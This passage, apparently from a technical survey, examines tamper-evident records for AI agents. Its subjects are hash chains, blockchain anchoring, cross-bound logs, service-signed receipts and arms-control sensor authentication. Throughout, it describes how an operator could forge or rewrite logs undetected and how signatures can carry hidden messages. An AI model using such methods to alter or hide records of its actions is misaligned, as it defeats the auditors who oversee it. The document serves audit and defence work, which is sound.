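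Certificate Transparency publishes its entries, which an operator can't do with a log full of customer data. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, proposes keeping the records private and sending only signed heads, called checkpoints, to the witnesses. An operator that chooses to publish checkpoints must declare the longest interval between them, so that a missing one is noticeable. It must also name its witnesses, and a witness that the operator runs itself counts only as a copy. Records added after the last witnessed checkpoint have no more protection than records in an unwitnessed log.

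Mih also distinguishes services that only timestamp a head from witnesses that compare it with the previous one. A timestamp authority would stamp both $T_5$ and $T_5'$ without detecting the conflict, because it does not store what it stamped before. Even a witness receives only hashes. It cannot produce a lost record, verify that a record is true, or detect a second log that the operator keeps under another name.

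### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports the most detailed test of anchoring for agent logs so far. The system records each action as an event with eight fields.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed, without its reasoning |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that applied, their verdicts and their version |
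| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what prompt they saw |
| Execution | The exact command or call that ran |
| Effects | The return value, change of state or error |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier outputs the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program, tools and packages |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent requested the action, and under what authority |

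Logging intent separately from execution lets a reader see whether the harness ran what the model requested. In the five-event example, exit code 1 would go under effects.

The recorder stores the full contents of an event separately and puts only their hash, with a few details such as the tool's name and the time, into a short record. A hash chain links these records. After every $N$ of them, which is 100 in most of the tests, the recorder closes an *epoch* and builds a Merkle tree over it. It then chains the root of the tree, $M_t$, to the result for the previous epoch:

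$$R_t = H(M_t \mathbin{\Vert} R_{t-1})$$

The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of $R_{t-1}$. If someone deletes an entire epoch, the next $R_t$ is no longer consistent with the remaining epochs.

The recorder anchors each root $R_t$ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and keep in agreement. A short program on the ledger stores the root, a pointer to the previous root, the sender's address, the epoch's number and the time. The contents of the events stay with the operator. If the same sender submits two different roots for one epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

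Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one, to find out what each layer contributes. They generated logs of up to 10,000 artificial events and repeated the timing tests 30 times. The times below are in microseconds (millionths of a second). One event in a hundred takes longer than the 99th-percentile figure.

| Configuration | What it adds | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
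|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON log | 20.3 | 30.7 | 272 |
| Schema | The eight fields in a compact fixed format | 6.0 | 10.0 | 476 |
| Chain | Hash chain | 48.2 | 76.8 | 477 |
| Merkle | Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 | 4,067.6 | 512 |
| Full | Signed transaction for the blockchain | 47.6 | 30,020.9 | 512 |

According to the paper's abstract, the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but these figures are totals. The plain log already takes about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the increase is roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. These times are tiny compared with a tool call, which may take seconds. The high values in the fourth column occur when an epoch closes and the recorder has to build the tree and sign the transaction. They exclude the time the network takes to accept the transaction.

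### What the detection tests measured

In the tampering tests, the team tried each attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, eight spread through the log and two at its end. A fork here means a second version of the log that branches from the first.

| Attack | Baseline | Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
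| Swap events | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the hash chain detected changes at nine positions out of ten. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that it missed changes to the last event because no later event held its hash. This implies that the simulated attacker changed an event without recomputing the later hashes. An attacker who recomputed them, as in the four-step forgery of record 2, would have left a valid chain, and the chain's detection rate would have been zero at every position.

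The 100% detection rate for the Merkle configuration has the same weakness. An altered event is detected because it no longer matches the leaf hash that the recorder saved when it closed the epoch, but someone who controls the machine could replace the saved hashes too. The log's length may also have raised the rate. Its ten thousand events filled exactly a hundred epochs, so every event was covered by a Merkle root. When a log stops partway through an epoch, no root covers the events in that epoch.

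The last row is the most relevant to a dishonest operator. In that test, the team used a separate recorder to create a second branch, like the one an operator would produce by rewriting the whole file, and compared its roots with those already anchored. No layer inside the operator's machine detected the branch, but comparing its roots with the outside record revealed it every time. This result follows from how hashes work, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements its design correctly.

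Most of the other evidence is also artificial. The team replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent, but these contained only 38 events and were used only to check timing. Another test used three invented incidents to see how easily an investigator could find the relevant events. A text search of the plain log for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. This improvement came from the fields, since the search doesn't need an anchor. The team didn't test any other anchoring method, such as a timestamp authority, so the tests cannot show that a blockchain works better.

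### The cost of a shorter window

An intruder or operator can still rewrite any events that the recorder has not yet anchored. Shorter epochs leave fewer events exposed but require more transactions. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for 100 transactions on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices. The table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, at one per second, on the main Ethereum blockchain and on a *second-layer* network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on the main chain in batches.

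| Events per epoch | Unprotected window | Main chain | Second-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The 3,000-fold difference in cost between the two networks comes entirely from the assumed prices, so the dollar figures are illustrative. But even if the second-layer price were ten times higher, 100-event epochs would cost $23 per 100,000 events, which is little for most businesses.

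The window is a bigger concern than the price because the recorder closes an epoch only after 100 events, however long they take. If the agent stood idle overnight after the five events in the example, the operator could change record 2 the next morning before any root had left the machine. A time limit like the interval in Mih's draft would close an epoch even when little is happening. A recorder could also immediately anchor the record of any irreversible action, such as a payment.

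### Whom each method asks the reader to trust

Bindschaedler and colleagues rely on argument to compare the ways of anchoring a head, and their comparison is more useful for choosing a method than the measurements are.

| Method | Whom or what the reader has to trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key | Whose key counts | Negligible |
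| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | Low |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and does not reverse settled entries | Nothing about where the head goes | Medium |

Whether a party is independent enough depends on the dispute. For example, Amazon's cloud service signs digests of its customers' activity logs, so Amazon is a reasonable witness in a dispute between two customers but a poor one in a dispute over its own agents. Co-signing changes the second row of the table, because the reader has to trust only that enough of the witnesses are honest.

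Most disputes arguably do not need a blockchain, because a company and its customer already have a contract and can name a timestamp authority in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues largely agree. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they think a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They think a public chain is justified when the parties have not committed to a neutral intermediary in advance. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also anchors agent records on a blockchain, but treats this as one way to deploy the design. Its main requirement is that someone outside the agent's own systems runs the anchor.

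A public chain is therefore most useful in a dispute between strangers. OpenAI and Hugging Face could not have picked a timestamp authority for the July intrusion beforehand, since neither expected it. Strangers could also use Surety's notices in the *New York Times*, which have worked since 1995 and don't require the parties to agree either, though they appear far less often than every hundred seconds. A court might also accept timestamps from two well-known authorities that neither side had chosen.

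People who use a blockchain still have to agree on some things. The reader has to know which address on the ledger belongs to the operator's recorder, and someone has to keep the records, because a root without its records shows only that a log once existed. Many second-layer networks also rely on a single company to order transactions, and an outage at that company lengthens the unprotected window. An operator can also lengthen the window deliberately by anchoring late. The ledger gives no alert when this happens, so someone has to know when the next root is due and watch for it.

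## Several recorders: binding separate logs together

A witness holds only hashes, so it can't restore an altered record. If the operator blames a disk fault for the mismatch between its file and the old head $h_5$, the auditor has nothing to put in the file's place. A second recorder with its own log of the same events might be able to provide a replacement.

Designers who rely on several recorders also *cross-bind* the logs by putting hashes from each log into the others, so that changing one log makes it contradict another.

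*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) argues that a record carries weight when its writer was present at the event but independent of the party it concerns. The paper traces this practice to Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, which were witnessed by named third parties using their own seals. An agent's own trace fails this test because the code that misbehaves may also write the trace.

A second writer can also help an honest operator. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel) describes "he-said-she-said situations" in which two computers accuse each other of having failed. An operator can defend itself much better if its log agrees with that of a service it doesn't control than if it has only its own log.

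### Exchanging heads

The simplest form of cross-binding is for each recorder to send its signed head to the other from time to time. The other recorder writes it into its own log like any other record. Take the harness and the database service, and call the database's records $d_1$ and $d_2$ and its heads $g_i = H(g_{i-1} \mathbin{\Vert} d_i)$. The exchange goes as follows:

1. After record 3, the harness signs its head $h_3$ and sends it along with the request to change the row.
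2. The database service checks the signature and writes $h_3$ into its log as $d_1$.
3. It changes the row, writes that down as $d_2$, and returns its own signed head $g_2$ with its reply.
4. The harness includes $g_2$ in record 4, next to the reply.

| Log | Record | Content | Head after this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | $r_2$ | Test process ends with exit code 1 | $h_2 = H(h_1 \mathbin{\Vert} r_2)$ |
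| Harness | $r_3$ | Model asks to change a database row | $h_3 = H(h_2 \mathbin{\Vert} r_3)$ |
| Database | $d_1$ | Signed head $h_3$ from the harness | $g_1 = H(g_0 \mathbin{\Vert} d_1)$ |
| Database | $d_2$ | Row changed | $g_2 = H(g_1 \mathbin{\Vert} d_2)$ |
| Harness | $r_4$ | Database accepts the change; signed head $g_2$ | $h_4 = H(h_3 \mathbin{\Vert} r_4)$ |

A week later, the operator changes exit code 1 to exit code 0 and repairs its chain, which changes its third head to $h_3'$. The database's record $d_1$ still contains the old $h_3$, which contradicts the altered log. The operator can't claim that the database service made up $h_3$, because the harness signed it.

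So far the database service has acted as a witness would, except that the exchange runs in both directions. If the service later deletes $d_2$ and denies that it changed the row, the harness can produce record 4, which contains $g_2$ with the service's signature.

Like any single head, $h_3$ doesn't show which record changed, and it can't expose a record that was false from the start.

*Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) develops this exchange for large groups of services that don't trust one another. It is meant for cases such as a regulator accusing an accountant of using outdated figures. To clear herself, the accountant has to show which documents her client gave her and when, even if the client has since erased its own records.

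In their design, a service sends each head together with a proof that it continues the last head the recipient knew. The recipient checks the proof and stores the head in an archive. It then computes its own next head as

$$T_{i+1} = H(i \mathbin{\Vert} T_i \mathbin{\Vert} H(s_i \mathbin{\Vert} e_i))$$

where $s_i$ is the hash of its own data and $e_i$ is the hash of the archive. In return, it sends a proof that the archive contains the sender's head and that $T_{i+1}$ depends on the archive. Without this last step, the sender would have to take it on trust that the recipient had stored anything.

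Several hundred services could exchange heads every ten minutes using between 2% and 8% of each server's processing capacity, even on the hardware of the time (two 1 GHz processors per server). The load on four recorders following one agent would be negligible.

A dishonest service can still equivocate by keeping two branches of its log and exchanging heads from one branch with service A and from the other with service C. Neither partner sees anything wrong. Maniatis and Baker acknowledge this but argue that only the dishonest service's clients suffer, because the order of events among the honest services remains correct. That doesn't help much in a dispute about an agent, where the injured party is often the operator's client. Maniatis and Baker planned to have each service pass on the signed heads it had received from the others, so that heads from both branches would reach the same service.

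Hof and Carle (2017) address the same problem for software updates to the Debian operating system in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*. They submit the head of the update log to a second log run by someone else, which they call cross logging. They say this requires much less cooperation between the two operators than other defences against equivocation.

### Proving the order of events when clocks disagree

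Exchanged heads also help when two recorders' clocks disagree. Suppose the harness records that the tests failed at 14:05, and the database, whose clock is nine minutes slow, records the row change at 13:58. Going by the timestamps, the agent changed the database before the tests failed.

The hashes show otherwise. The database's $d_1$ contains $h_3$, which depends on record 2, so nobody could have computed $h_3$ before record 2 existed. The database therefore wrote $d_1$, and then $d_2$, after the harness recorded the exit code. Record 4 of the harness contains $g_2$, so $d_2$ must be older than record 4. This places the database's record of the row change between two records in the harness's log, without relying on either clock.

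Maniatis and Baker, drawing on Leslie Lamport's work on ordering events in distributed systems, apply the same reasoning to any step in another service's log. Service A finds the last of its own heads that B had acknowledged by that step and the first head from B that arrived afterwards. In their example, these two heads place step 2 of B's log between steps 1 and 5 of A's. More frequent exchanges narrow the interval but require more messages. The exchanged heads can't order two events that fall within the same interval.

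These proofs show the order in which the recorders wrote their entries. If the harness held back the exit code until after the database had replied, the hashes would correctly show that the test was recorded later, even if it finished first.

A proof of order can also remain usable after the service it came from shuts down. If the accountant had placed her client's documents on the timelines of two other services before the client went out of business, she could still show afterward when the documents existed.

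### Two records of the same call

Exchanging heads binds whole logs together. To bind individual events, both sides of a call can store the same identifier with the hash of the request and the hash of the reply. In the test run, the request $q$ is the command to run the tests, and the reply $p$ is the exit code, written in a canonical form that both recorders use.

1. The harness picks an identifier, say 0417, and writes it down with $H(q)$.
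2. It passes the identifier to the test process. The operating-system recorder sees the process start and stores 0417 with its own hash of the command.
3. When the process ends, the operating-system recorder reads the exit code and stores 0417 with $H(p)$.
4. The harness receives the exit code and stores 0417 with $H(p)$ in record 2.

If the operator later changes record 2 to exit code 0, it has to replace the stored hash with $H(p')$. The operating-system recorder's entry for 0417 still contains $H(p)$. A reader can compute the hash of "exit code 1", see that it matches the hash in that entry, and conclude which record changed and what it contained before.

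Paired records can also expose a harness that falsely recorded "exit code 0" from the start, provided that the operating-system recorder took its value from the process and not from the harness. Comparing two logs for such disagreements is called reconciliation. But someone who controls both machines can alter both records in the same way, so something outside those machines must also protect the pair.

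Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, combined paired records with exchanged heads. Their system is for networks whose computers belong to different organisations. When computer A sends a message to computer B, the following happens:

1. A records the message as sent and attaches a signed head that covers this record.
2. B recomputes the head from the message and checks the signature. If it is valid, B records the message as received and includes A's signed head in the record. If it isn't, B discards the message.
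3. B returns an acknowledgement with its own signed head, which covers the new record.
4. A keeps the acknowledgement. If none arrives, A takes the message to B's witnesses, who put it to B again.

Afterwards, A can't deny sending the message and B can't deny receiving it. B also can't invent a message from A, because the record would need a head signed by A.

Unlike witnesses that only co-sign heads, PeerReview's witnesses read the log. They collect the signed heads that B has given to others, pick the earliest and the latest, and request all the records in between. If B has kept two branches, some of its signed heads won't fit into the chain, and the signatures prove B's misconduct to anyone. The witnesses then feed the logged inputs into their own copy of B's software and compare its outputs with those in the log.

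This replay works only for software that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models as usually run don't meet that condition, but a harness might, if its log recorded the model's replies as messages from another computer. Witnesses could then check whether the harness had carried out the tool calls that the model requested.

One test of PeerReview used an email system that stored three copies of each object on different computers. All three computers holding one object falsely replied that it did not exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first wrong answer. The computer that had put the object into the system and the one that asked for it were never online at the same time, so they could not have resolved the problem by contacting each other.

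Signing and verifying added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request to a file server. When each server also audited two others, its capacity fell to about a third. In the email system, five witnesses per computer raised average network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Much of the auditing can be postponed until quiet periods, but this delays fault detection.

Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that PeerReview can't detect some faults. If a faulty computer sends an incriminating message to another faulty computer that doesn't disclose it, no honest party can expose the sender. A missing acknowledgement is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the network may be slow. PeerReview also can't check information that comes from outside the system, such as a faulty weather station's report of a heavy gale when there is only a light breeze. Similarly, a replay could catch a harness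 that treated exit code 1 as 0, but not a faulty test program that returned 0 when the tests had failed.

### One record over all channels

A *joint record* goes further and hashes together the matching entries from all channels that observed an action. For the change to the database, these would be the proxy's copy of the model's request, $x$, the harness's record, $r_4$, and the database's record, $d_2$:

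$$J = H(\text{identifier} \mathbin{\Vert} H(x) \mathbin{\Vert} H(r_4) \mathbin{\Vert} H(d_2))$$

Each recorder then stores $J$ in its own log. A reader who receives the three records can recompute $J$ to check whether they belong together.

This guards against forgeries that combine genuine records from different runs. For example, someone could present the record of a successful test from Monday's run with the database change from Tuesday's, as if both came from the same run. Both records would still have valid hashes and signatures.

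Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested a joint record for agents that answer questions from documents. Its hash covers a statement in the agent's answer, the statement's place in the log, the passage that the agent cited, the version of the source, and the run's history up to the answer. They made 1,280 attempts to swap one of these parts for a genuine part from elsewhere, and the joint record exposed 1,275 of them. For attacks that moved a statement to a place where it didn't belong, they compared it with weaker ways of linking the parts:

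| How the record links the statement to the run | Share of moved statements detected |
|---|---|
| Separate citation and log | 18% |
| The same, with a shared run number | 23% |
| Joint record | 99% |

The run number helped so little partly because all statements from the same run share it. Hu and colleagues also tried removing one binding at a time, and detection of the kind of swap that binding guards against fell to between 2% and 6%, while the other checks kept working. A joint record therefore protects only the parts whose hashes go into it.

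In these tests, one program recorded all the parts, and the paper assumes it is honest, so the results show the value of linking records but not of having independent recorders. With several recorders, someone has to gather the hashes. If the harness does this, it controls which records count as matching, so each of the other recorders should check that its own entry is in $J$ under the right identifier before storing $J$. The joint record isn't ready until the slowest recorder delivers, which is awkward if a company delivers its logs once a day.

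### What an undetected rewrite would take

With heads travelling between several logs, a forger has to alter more than one of them. Suppose the database service also sends its head $g_2$ to the proxy, which stores it. The operator now wants to hide the change to record 2:

1. It recomputes the harness's chain, which turns $h_3$ into $h_3'$.
2. The database's $d_1$ contains $h_3$, so the forger must replace it with $h_3'$, newly signed by the harness.
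3. This changes the database's heads $g_1$ and $g_2$.
4. The proxy's log contains the old $g_2$ with the database's signature, so the forger has to change that record too and needs the database's key to sign the new head.

The forger must control the proxy, even though the proxy never received a head from the harness. In general, to alter a record undetected, a forger must control every recorder whose later log commits to that record, either directly or through other logs. If even one of those recorders is honest, a reader can expose the change by obtaining its log and comparing it with the others.

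The group can be smaller than it looks. If the operating-system recorder last received a head from the harness after record 1, it holds $h_1$, which the forgery doesn't change. This recorder would then matter only because it keeps its own entry for call 0417. Until the harness sends out a head that covers record 2, no exchanged head would reveal a rewrite of that record. Anchoring leaves the same unprotected window, but here the window closes whenever the harness calls a service that stores its head, which may be every few seconds for a busy agent.

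The number of parties that control the recorders matters more than the number of recorders. In the five-event example, the operator probably runs the harness, the proxy and the operating-system recorder. Binding those three logs together helps against an intruder who breaks into one of the machines, but it gives almost no protection against the operator. The only real obstacle to tampering by the operator is the database service's $d_1$.

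### Sello: receipts signed by the service

In *Sello*, Figuera builds a whole system on the service that receives an agent's call, because it is the one party that the operator doesn't control. The service signs a *receipt*, which here means a signed statement by a party to an action that the action took place as described. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Figuera uses "owner" to mean the person for whom the agent acts, and the operator may be a separate hosting company.

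He took the idea from Apple's Find My network. A lost AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its location in encrypted messages that only its owner can read. In Sello, the agent corresponds to the AirTag, and the services it calls correspond to the iPhones.

A call to the database service would work like this:

1. The agent presents an *authorisation token*, a signed file that entitles it to use the service, and the service checks the token's signature.
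2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of the request and the reply, the result (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
5. It submits the result to a Merkle log whose heads independent witnesses co-sign.

Every receipt carries the hash of the token in readable form, so the owner finds the receipts by computing that hash and searching the log for it. The owner then checks that each receipt is in the log, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

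The service needs the owner's public key to encrypt the receipts, but it usually can't identify the agent's owner. It can't rely on the agent for the key, because a compromised agent could supply someone else's and leave the owner with unreadable receipts. Figuera therefore puts the owner's public key in the authorisation token. The issuer's signature covers the whole token, so it becomes invalid if the agent swaps the key.

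This moves some of the trust to whoever issues the token. Figuera assumes that the attacker may control the operator's entire infrastructure but has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key. He doesn't say this about the issuer's key. An operator that issued the tokens itself could name its own key in them, so the issuer needs to be independent of the operator as well.

Sello checks whether a signing key was valid when the log added the receipt, rather than on the date written in the receipt. Suppose a thief steals the database service's signing key on 10 March, and the service revokes it on 12 March. On 15 March the thief signs a false receipt, dates it 5 March, and submits it to the log. Sello rejects the receipt because the log added it on 15 March, after the key was revoked. If Sello went by the date in the receipt, it would accept the forgery.

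Figuera acknowledges that forgeries reaching the log between 10 and 12 March still pass the check. The check also has a small drawback for honest services. He recommends that a service answer the agent at once and submit the receipt in the background, so a genuine receipt still waiting when the service revokes its key would arrive too late and fail.

Figuera measured the time and storage that receipts require on a laptop with an Apple M2 processor. The test used a simulated log in the same program, so the times exclude the network and the public log. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt occupied 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the request. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The work is negligible for most services, but one that handles 1,000 calls per second in a single process would use nearly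 half of a processor core for receipts.

The paper is unusually frank about what Sello can't do:

- An action that involves no participating service produces no receipt.
- A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. Figuera hopes that a real action will often leave receipts from several services, but he doesn't turn this into a formal check.
- A service can sign a second receipt for something that happened once. The owner's software merges receipts that match to the second, and flags other repeats only as unusual.
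- The company that runs the log can return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten will pass every check.
- An owner who loses the private key can never read the old receipts again.
- The registry of services' keys is a single signed file, which Figuera calls a stopgap.

The biggest obstacle is that no service issues such receipts. Figuera asks why any would in 2026 and answers "they wouldn't". He suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could refuse to settle calls without one, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. Tying receipts to settlement looks the most promising, because a service that wants to be paid already has a reason to document what it did.

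Even with full adoption, Sello would cover only part of the five-event example. The database service would sign a receipt for the row change. But the tests ran on the operator's own machine, so no outside service received the exit code, and the operator could change record 2 without contradicting any receipt. Sending the head $h_3$ with the database request would close this gap, because the service could include it in its receipt. Sello's format lets a service define additional fields.

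The receipt also contains only hashes of the request and the reply. An owner who wants to know which row changed needs the original request, and the operator may be the only one who has kept it.

### Receipts signed on the agent's side

In most other receipt systems, the operator holds the signing key. Figuera compares Sello with seven of them and finds none in which the receiving service signs. This slightly understates what Signet does. Signet is a program for agents' tool calls, and Figuera himself writes that since version 0.4 the tool's server has signed its responses with its own key.

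*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes *AgentBound*, which uses two signatures. Before an agent acts, an enforcement service checks the planned action against the agent's permissions, the owner's rules, and a description of what the action does on the target site, then applies the strictest of the three verdicts. In one example, an agent has permission to launch an advertising campaign, but the owner's rules call for a review, so the decision is "review" and a human has to approve. The agent signs the resulting receipt, and the enforcement service then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature.

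Neither party alone can alter such a receipt without invalidating a signature. The receipt also identifies the exact version of each rule, so an auditor can repeat the decision and see whether the rules led to it. An auditor can't do that with a Sello receipt, which doesn't record why the service or anyone else allowed the action.

But AgentBound's receipt dates from before the action, so it is evidence that the enforcement service approved the campaign, not that the advertising site launched it. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the enforcement service or its keys, and they haven't yet published test results. The operator may well run that service itself. Both signatures would then come from the operator's side in a dispute with a customer, and would do more to protect the operator from its agent than to protect the customer from the operator.

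*Epistemic Guard*, a Python package by Maxwell (2026), has a similar limit. It signs receipts for tool calls in a separate proxy process, so that the agent can't reach the key, and it records replies as they arrive from the tool's server. In a test with 40 calls, it correctly distinguished successful calls from calls that the server rejected, calls that failed and calls during which the server crashed. Maxwell explicitly excludes servers that report success when nothing happened. In that case, the proxy would sign the "success" it received.

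### Recorders that fail together

Two recorders are better than one only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each of two recorders gets 5% of events wrong. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same event with a probability of

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

or 0.25%. Now suppose that a tenth of each recorder's failures have a common cause that affects both, such as a full disk on a machine they share. The common cause strikes in 0.5% of cases, and each recorder fails on its own in the remaining 4.5%:

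$$0.1 \times 0.05 + (0.9 \times 0.05)^2 \approx 0.0050 + 0.0020 = 0.0070$$

Joint failures are now almost three times as frequent, at 0.7%. Adding more recorders of the same kind doesn't help much, because the common cause hits all of them:

| Recorders (illustrative figures) | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
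| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |

If the recorders fail independently, adding a third makes a joint failure twenty times rarer. But the common cause keeps the joint failure rate at 0.5% or higher no matter how many recorders there are, so removing it would help far more than adding a third recorder.

Recorders of AI agents have many possible causes of failure in common. They may run in the same cloud account, use the same software library to read tool calls, or be managed by the same administrator. The arithmetic also assumes that failures happen by chance. An operator that controls both recorders and wants to falsify an event can make both fail on that event, and then the second recorder adds no protection.

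A shared source of information is harder to spot than a shared machine. The proxy gets the exit code from the harness, so if the harness wrongly reports exit code 0, both logs will contain the error. The call identifiers will still match, the exchanged heads will verify, and a joint record over the two entries will be valid, because binding the logs proves only that they agree.

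## Physical sensors: trusting a record because of the device that made it

When several logs have copied a value from the same source, a reader who doubts the value has to check that source. People who rely on physical devices start with the source. They accept a record because they trust the device that made it, and they put most of their effort into making that device hard to copy, open or replace.

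*Sensor-based authentication* means trusting a record because of the device that made it. A sensor here is a recorder that measures something physical, such as ground vibrations, electric current or the light in an optical fibre. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) explains that inspectors need confidence that their equipment reports accurately on what it monitors. They also need to know that the data came from that equipment within the agreed time window, and that nobody changed them afterwards. Signatures can establish where data came from, but not whether the instrument measures correctly.

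### Keys, fingerprints and enclosures

The usual way to tie a reading to a device is to store a private key inside the device, which signs each reading without revealing the key. Some cameras now sign photographs this way. The mathematics is the same as when a harness signs its log, but here even the device's owner should be unable to extract the key.

A chip with a *physical unclonable function* (PUF) doesn't have to store its key. It can compute the key whenever needed, using small, unavoidable manufacturing differences between chips of the same design. In one common type of PUF, these differences determine whether each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the chip is switched on, and the key is derived from the resulting pattern. Arms Control Association's *The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control* suggests that such devices could help inspectors verify individual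 nuclear warheads, rather than only the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

The pattern varies a little with temperature and voltage, so a checker has to allow for some differences. Suppose a pattern has 256 bits, the same chip typically gets 13 of them wrong on a later reading, and a different chip disagrees on about 128. The checker could accept any reading with up to 40 differences. To compute the same key every time, the chip first corrects these errors with an error-correcting code. Someone also has to record the original pattern before the device goes into use. If a forger swaps the chip before that recording, the checker will accept the wrong chip as genuine.

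Keys and PUFs need protection from anyone who can open the device. A *tamper-evident enclosure* shows that someone has opened it, and some also destroy their contents. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* describes enclosures for sensors at inactive chemical weapons sites, which assure inspectors that nobody is secretly using the sites. The chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) describes wrapping an optical fibre around an object and using interference in the light to detect a change in length of less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

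Destroying a key is difficult. Anderson describes a control device for airborne command posts that was built to blow itself up if someone tampered with it. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion, so the engineers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

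An attacker may not need to open the device. In the university lecture *Sound and Sensors*, Fu (2025) describes *transduction attacks*, which exploit the physics of a sensor to make it report false but coherent readings. The sensor then signs these readings, with its key still safe and its enclosure still closed.

### Seismic sensors on another state's territory

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on these problems for treaties that limit nuclear tests. States usually test nuclear weapons underground, and the best evidence available to outsiders is the shaking of the ground, so an inspecting state wants seismic sensors near the test sites. But the state under inspection, the *host*, owns the sites and controls everything around the sensor, including the cable that carries its data.

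Anderson explains that the designers protected the sensors by putting them in a steel tube, lowering it into a borehole and filling the hole with concrete. Anyone trying to dig out the tube would shake the sensors, which would very probably record the attempt. Inspectors could also visit at random.

Arms control specialists have a term for addressing each side's concern. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, defines *authentication* as the process by which the inspecting side gains confidence that the reported characteristics are true. *Certification* is the process by which the host gains confidence that its sensitive information stays secure.

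A sensor produced around 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) a day. That was too much for one-time codes, which use up a new secret key for every message, so the designers chose RSA digital signatures. If an official of either state had held the signing key, that state could later have disowned an embarrassing reading by claiming that the official had defected and forged it. The sensor therefore had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed the device, so that no official ever had a copy.

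Both sides also had to accept a device that one of them had built. Several proposed procedures used *cut and choose*, in which one side builds a set of identical devices and the other takes some of them apart. Suppose the builder delivers ten, and the other side picks nine at random to dismantle and installs the tenth. A builder who rigs one device has a one in ten chance that it ends up in the borehole. Rigging two or more is certain to be caught, provided the inspectors can recognise a rigged device.

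*How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) ends with a scheme that chains two or more authentication channels. Each party contributes one channel and has to trust only its own. The host can read all the data at any time, since none of it is secret. Nobody can forge a reading undetectably unless all the parties collude, and an outside arbiter can be convinced that the data are authentic.

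Simmons explicitly assumed that a working system for collecting the data existed, and considered only deceptions that manipulate the data, such as forging, changing or resending them. Several parties' keys can protect a seismometer's reading, but the reading still comes from a single instrument.

Another Sandia paper, *Authentication of Data for Monitoring a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Draelos, 1996), recommends using public-key methods at all critical stations of the treaty's monitoring network. Tampering is a real danger for seismic sensors in general. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that a Greek team interrupted and falsified data from networked sensors. The treaty's organisation sends its data through encrypted connections, which make the data very hard to alter in transit but don't protect them afterwards. Anyone who has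 kept a signed reading, by contrast, can check it years later.

### Messages hidden in a signature

The host was right to worry about leaks, because the signatures themselves could leak information. *The History of Subliminal Channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Trucks would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report and sign a single bit indicating whether the silo held a missile.

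Ten more bits would have been enough to identify the silo, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Anderson shows how a sensor could hide them, using the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a later standard. To sign a message, the device picks a random number $k$ and computes one part of the signature as

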